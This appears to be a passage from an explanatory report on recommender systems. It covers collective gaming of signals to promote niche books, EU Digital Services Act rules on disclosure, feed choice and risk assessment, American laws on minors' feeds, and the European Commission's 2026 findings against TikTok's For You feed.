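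Now three fans of the popular book pretend their interest in the niche one is 0.9. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 2.17, so the system learns it and recommends the niche book to the four people who like it. The three fans still get the popular book, because 0.9 is below their interest of 1 in that book. If they had pretended their interest was 1.2, the system would have recommended the niche book to them too.

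The log now overstates three people's interest, but the recommendations are better for four people and worse for nobody. Fedorova and colleagues prove that such gains are possible when the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's and the exaggeration is neither too small nor too large. They also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a book review site. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the simulated campaign was very large, with 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books taking part.

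A platform that values engagement can gain as well, because the protest adds activity. But coordinated groups can use the same tactics against a creator, and Cunningham and colleagues report that people already use blocks and reports strategically to influence other users' feeds. Some platforms respond by capping the effect of these signals or by giving each user a trust score. A cap weakens harassment campaigns, but it also weakens campaigns for neglected authors and gives less control to people who report a post because they don't want to see it.

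## What the law requires of recommender systems

Platforms decide which controls to offer and how much each one affects recommendations, but governments have begun to take some of those decisions away. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) includes requirements that companies disclose how their recommenders work, offer another feed, and assess and reduce the harm their recommenders may do. It is harder for a law to change what a recommender optimises, but the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, is now trying to do this with TikTok.

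### Disclosure

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, explain their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. Small companies are exempt.

The article does not require a company to publish its weights. Meta's public descriptions list many of the predictions behind its feeds but not how much each one counts. X does publish its weights, but many people misread the weight for reports. A sentence on how rare reports are would have been more informative than the number.

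An end-to-end model may have no parameters that a person could interpret. Kuaishou could truthfully describe the reward for OneRec as a learned blend of clicks, long views, likes and other actions, but a user would still not know why a particular video appeared. Regulators can ask for more than users get, because Article 40 lets the Commission demand an explanation of how a very large platform designs and tests its recommender.

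China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, also require companies to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their systems. Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

### A choice of feed

Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommenders, at least one option that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts and a list of the most popular videos in a country both meet this requirement.

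A non-profiled feed can still rank by engagement. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, replaced personal recommendations with videos popular locally and around the world. Such a feed cannot respond to one person's weakness for diet videos, but it favours posts with very high reach, and Facebook users were more likely to call those posts bad for the world than average posts.

Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several options to let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app that shows the feed. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 to enforce this kind of choice on Facebook and Instagram. According to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) (roughly, "From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"), the court ordered Meta to let users switch easily where they see the feed and to remember their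 choice when they check their messages or close the app. The appeal court upheld the ruling in full and doubled the penalty for non-compliance.

Choosing a feed without profiling is much less useful if the choice resets each time the user opens the app. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day and forgets to switch four times would get the profiled feed in 40% of those sessions.

Bits of Freedom spent months testing whether Meta obeyed. Two months after many users had received the new interface, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta was also showing different versions to different groups, so the testers could not always tell an experiment from a bug or a refusal to comply. By August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying with every order. Meta has taken the case to the highest Dutch court, and the two sides still disagree about whether it complied on time.

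### How many people switch

The rules differ in which feed people get if they do nothing.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Feed if they do nothing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | Everyone on very large platforms in the EU | Profiled | In force |
| China's 2022 rules | Everyone | Profiled | In force |
| Australia's "my feed, my way" plan | Everyone | Profiled | Planned, as of September 2026 |
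| California's SB 976 | Minors | Non-profiled | A judge refused to block it in August 2026 |

China's rules require companies to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. They also let people delete the tags a system has attached to them. Australia's plan would let people replace the algorithm with a feed of posts from friends, family and pages they follow.

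eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, told the same outlet that people who do so will find the new feed "quieter than the one they left".

Probably fewer than one in five users switch, at least where the option is hard to find. Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, and defaults strongly affect what people choose, as they did when Meta let people hide like counts. X is an exception. About a quarter of the Americans in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were already using its chronological feed, but X shows that feed in a tab next to the algorithmic one, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study of feeds.

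TikTok has about 170 million users in the EU, so 1.7 million people would use the right if 1% switched from the profiled feed, and 34 million would if 20% did. Uptake alone would not show whether people are satisfied with the profiled feed or better off without it. Inertia would also keep uptake low, and Facebook's chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources.

The choice Article 38 gives users is also crude, because someone who wants to stop seeing diet videos has to give up personalized recommendations about everything else. The company decides what the alternative will be and has little reason to make it good.

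### American laws on feeds for minors

California's law restricts personalised feeds for children by default instead of relying on them to opt out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that SB 976 requires a parent's verifiable consent before platforms can show minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds that personalise posts using the user's past behaviour. The law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day, and from 2027 companies must assess whether each user is a minor. New York passed a similar law in 2024, to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalised the rules for enforcing it.

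Both laws exempt posts that a minor has expressly asked for, such as those from accounts they follow. Platforms can therefore use a minor's stated preferences to choose what to show them, but need a parent's agreement to use inferred preferences.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that California's law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation as protected expression. But the Court had not decided whether that protection covers feeds that respond solely to how users act online. On 5 August 2026 federal judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the companies were unlikely to win, and wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

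The mirror comparison describes a recommender's predictions fairly well but its value function poorly. Users' behaviour does not determine that a reply counts for more than a like on X, and Facebook was judging what its feed was for when it decided in 2018 to favour conversation. Davila's reasoning could also give companies an odd incentive. A company whose feed demotes hostile posts or favours agreement across divides expresses a view about what is good for people, so its feed would have a better claim to constitutional protection than one that ranks purely by predicted watch time.

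Americans have also sued platforms without relying on such laws. A 20-year-old Californian accused Meta and YouTube of building addictive products that harm children, and Mark Zuckerberg testified at the trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. That summer Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement, according to *Voor Meta zijn miljoenenboetes een vaste kostenpost* (roughly, "For Meta, fines in the millions are a fixed cost") by the Dutch campaign group The Firewall. Netkwesties' *Meta betaalt miljarden in Trump-land en past apps aan* ("Meta pays billions in Trump country and changes its apps") reports that Meta will also change its apps, and that critics think the changes do not go far enough. A settlement binds only the company that signs it and does not establish what a court would have required of others.

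### Assessing and reducing risks

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, public health and mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to these risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them, which may include changing the recommender. Fines for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

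These articles let the company decide how to measure a risk. Isola (2026) gives an example in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* In its 2025 assessment, TikTok acknowledges that seeing many similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people even if each video is within the rules. But TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also covers long hours of use and social comparison, so readers cannot tell how it rated the effect of the recommender itself.

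TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which avoids recommending a run of similar videos on certain themes. The assessment gives no limit on repetition. It supports its rating of the remaining risk partly with the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules, although dispersion applies to videos that do not break them. Isola points out that the number of removals does not show whether someone is still getting a fifth video on the same theme.

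A limit set as a share of the feed could also leave many such videos in place. If dispersion allowed one video in ten to be about dieting, someone who watched 300 videos a day would still see 30 dieting videos.

The Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 under these and related rules. TikTok can still contest the evidence.

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The European Commission argued that constant new videos put people into an "autopilot mode" that can reduce self-control. It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It considered the screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and said the parental controls required too much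 time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

A European Commission spokesperson said at the *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026) that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

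Engineers who build retention systems treat frequent app opening as a success, while the Commission treats it as a possible symptom of compulsion. Kuaishou's system, for example, receives more reward the sooner a person reopens the app. Usage logs alone cannot show which interpretation is right for a given person.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (July 2026) concerns whose videos the recommender may use. TikTok lets minors make their accounts public, and it can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The Commission wants minors' videos to be visible by default only to people the minors have accepted, and it wants TikTok to stop recommending those videos in the For You feed. TikTok could comply by filtering out the videos before ranking, without changing what the ranking optimises.

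On 6 November the European Commission challenged the ranking itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, objecting that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean harmful repetition, not the drift towards extreme politics that audits of YouTube have mostly failed to find.

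### When watching counts as wanting

The Commission's central criticism is about what TikTok's system infers from behavior. When a person repeatedly watches or likes videos that may distress them, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest", according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release at length. The Commission concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk and that its safeguards were ineffective. It said pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's request.

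*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports what officials told journalists. Investigators examined some 20,000 videos, deliberately chosen to break neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and consulted psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. The officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. This is compatible with the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button worked well until the accounts went back to watching. Officials also said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms cannot find ways around them, which means outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the evidence is.

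TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works. It says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026). TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides.

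The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. The example below uses invented numbers to show what dropping viewing time could do. The score is 0.01 × predicted seconds of viewing + 1 × P(like) − 10 × P("not interested"). Anna watches weight-loss videos to the end but rarely likes them, and Ben watches them and often likes them.

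| | Predicted viewing | P(like) | P("not interested") | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video, for Anna | 40 seconds | 3% | 1% | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Weight-loss video, for Ben | 40 seconds | 20% | 0.2% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Gardening video, for either | 15 seconds | 4% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The gardening video now ranks first in Anna's feed. Ben's feed does not change, although the Commission is just as worried about people who like such videos. The distress that leads someone to watch a video for a long time can also lead them to give an explicit signal, such as a like.

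Dropping viewing time would also remove skips as a signal. Swiping away is the easiest way to reject a video on a full-screen feed, but the system would no longer learn anything when someone swiped away from a distressing clip after one second, unless they also found the button for rejecting it. TikTok could avoid this by counting short viewings against a video without counting long ones in its favour. The Commission would also have to specify whether TikTok may still use people's viewing history to predict their likes. If it may, what Anna watched would still shape her feed indirectly.

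Testing a safeguard can leave some users unprotected. According to Martin, US senators have demanded answers from TikTok about a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal review, reported by Bloomberg, showed that he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Article 35 requires effective safeguards, and a control group is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works. But a platform of TikTok's size could learn this from a far smaller group and end the test as soon as the benefit was clear.

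### Rules about the objective

Some rules also restrict what a recommender may optimise for. China's 2022 rules forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending. They also encourage companies to break up runs of similar content and require them to promote "mainstream" values, as defined by the state. The ban on inducing addiction has not stopped Chinese companies from optimising for return visits. In 2023, a year after the rules took effect, Kuaishou published its system for shortening the time between a user's sessions.

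The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying "solely" on engagement when they recommend content to children. According to Martin, officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. A company that also gave a tiny weight to a predicted survey answer would no longer be relying solely on engagement, and that prediction may itself consist mostly of engagement predictions.

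Critics of such rules argue that a law cannot set a better objective unless someone can measure it. Platforms cannot follow an instruction to "maximise well-being", because nobody can measure how a single video affects well-being. "Follow explicit preferences" is more practical, but people's answers depend on how the question is asked, and people can sincerely approve of things that are bad for them.

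Outsiders also struggle to tell what a company is optimising. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) compare an ideal of independent advice with fifteen other objectives that could shape a platform's recommendations, from selling advertising space to learning users' preferences. They describe a gap between the design choices outsiders can observe and the objectives behind them. For example, a company that demotes links to other sites in its feed may be trying to reduce spam or to keep people from leaving.

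The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from unfairly ranking their own products above rivals'. Regulators can check this by comparing where similar products appear, but they have no comparable way to check whether people wanted what they watched.

The argument about measurement is strong against laws that prescribe an objective, but weaker against laws that ban the use of a particular signal or require a different default. California's legislators could decide that parents should approve a teenager's use of a feed based on profiling without knowing which feed is best for the teenager. Such rules can still make things worse, and finding out whether they do requires measurement.

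A law could also require platforms to put the same questions, written by the regulator, to random samples of users and publish the results. One question could be whether users wanted to stop earlier than they did. Companies would no longer choose the wording, but the results would still depend on which users answered. Companies would also be tempted to train their recommenders on the official questions, so the regulator would have to withhold some, much as the Commission now does with its tests of TikTok.
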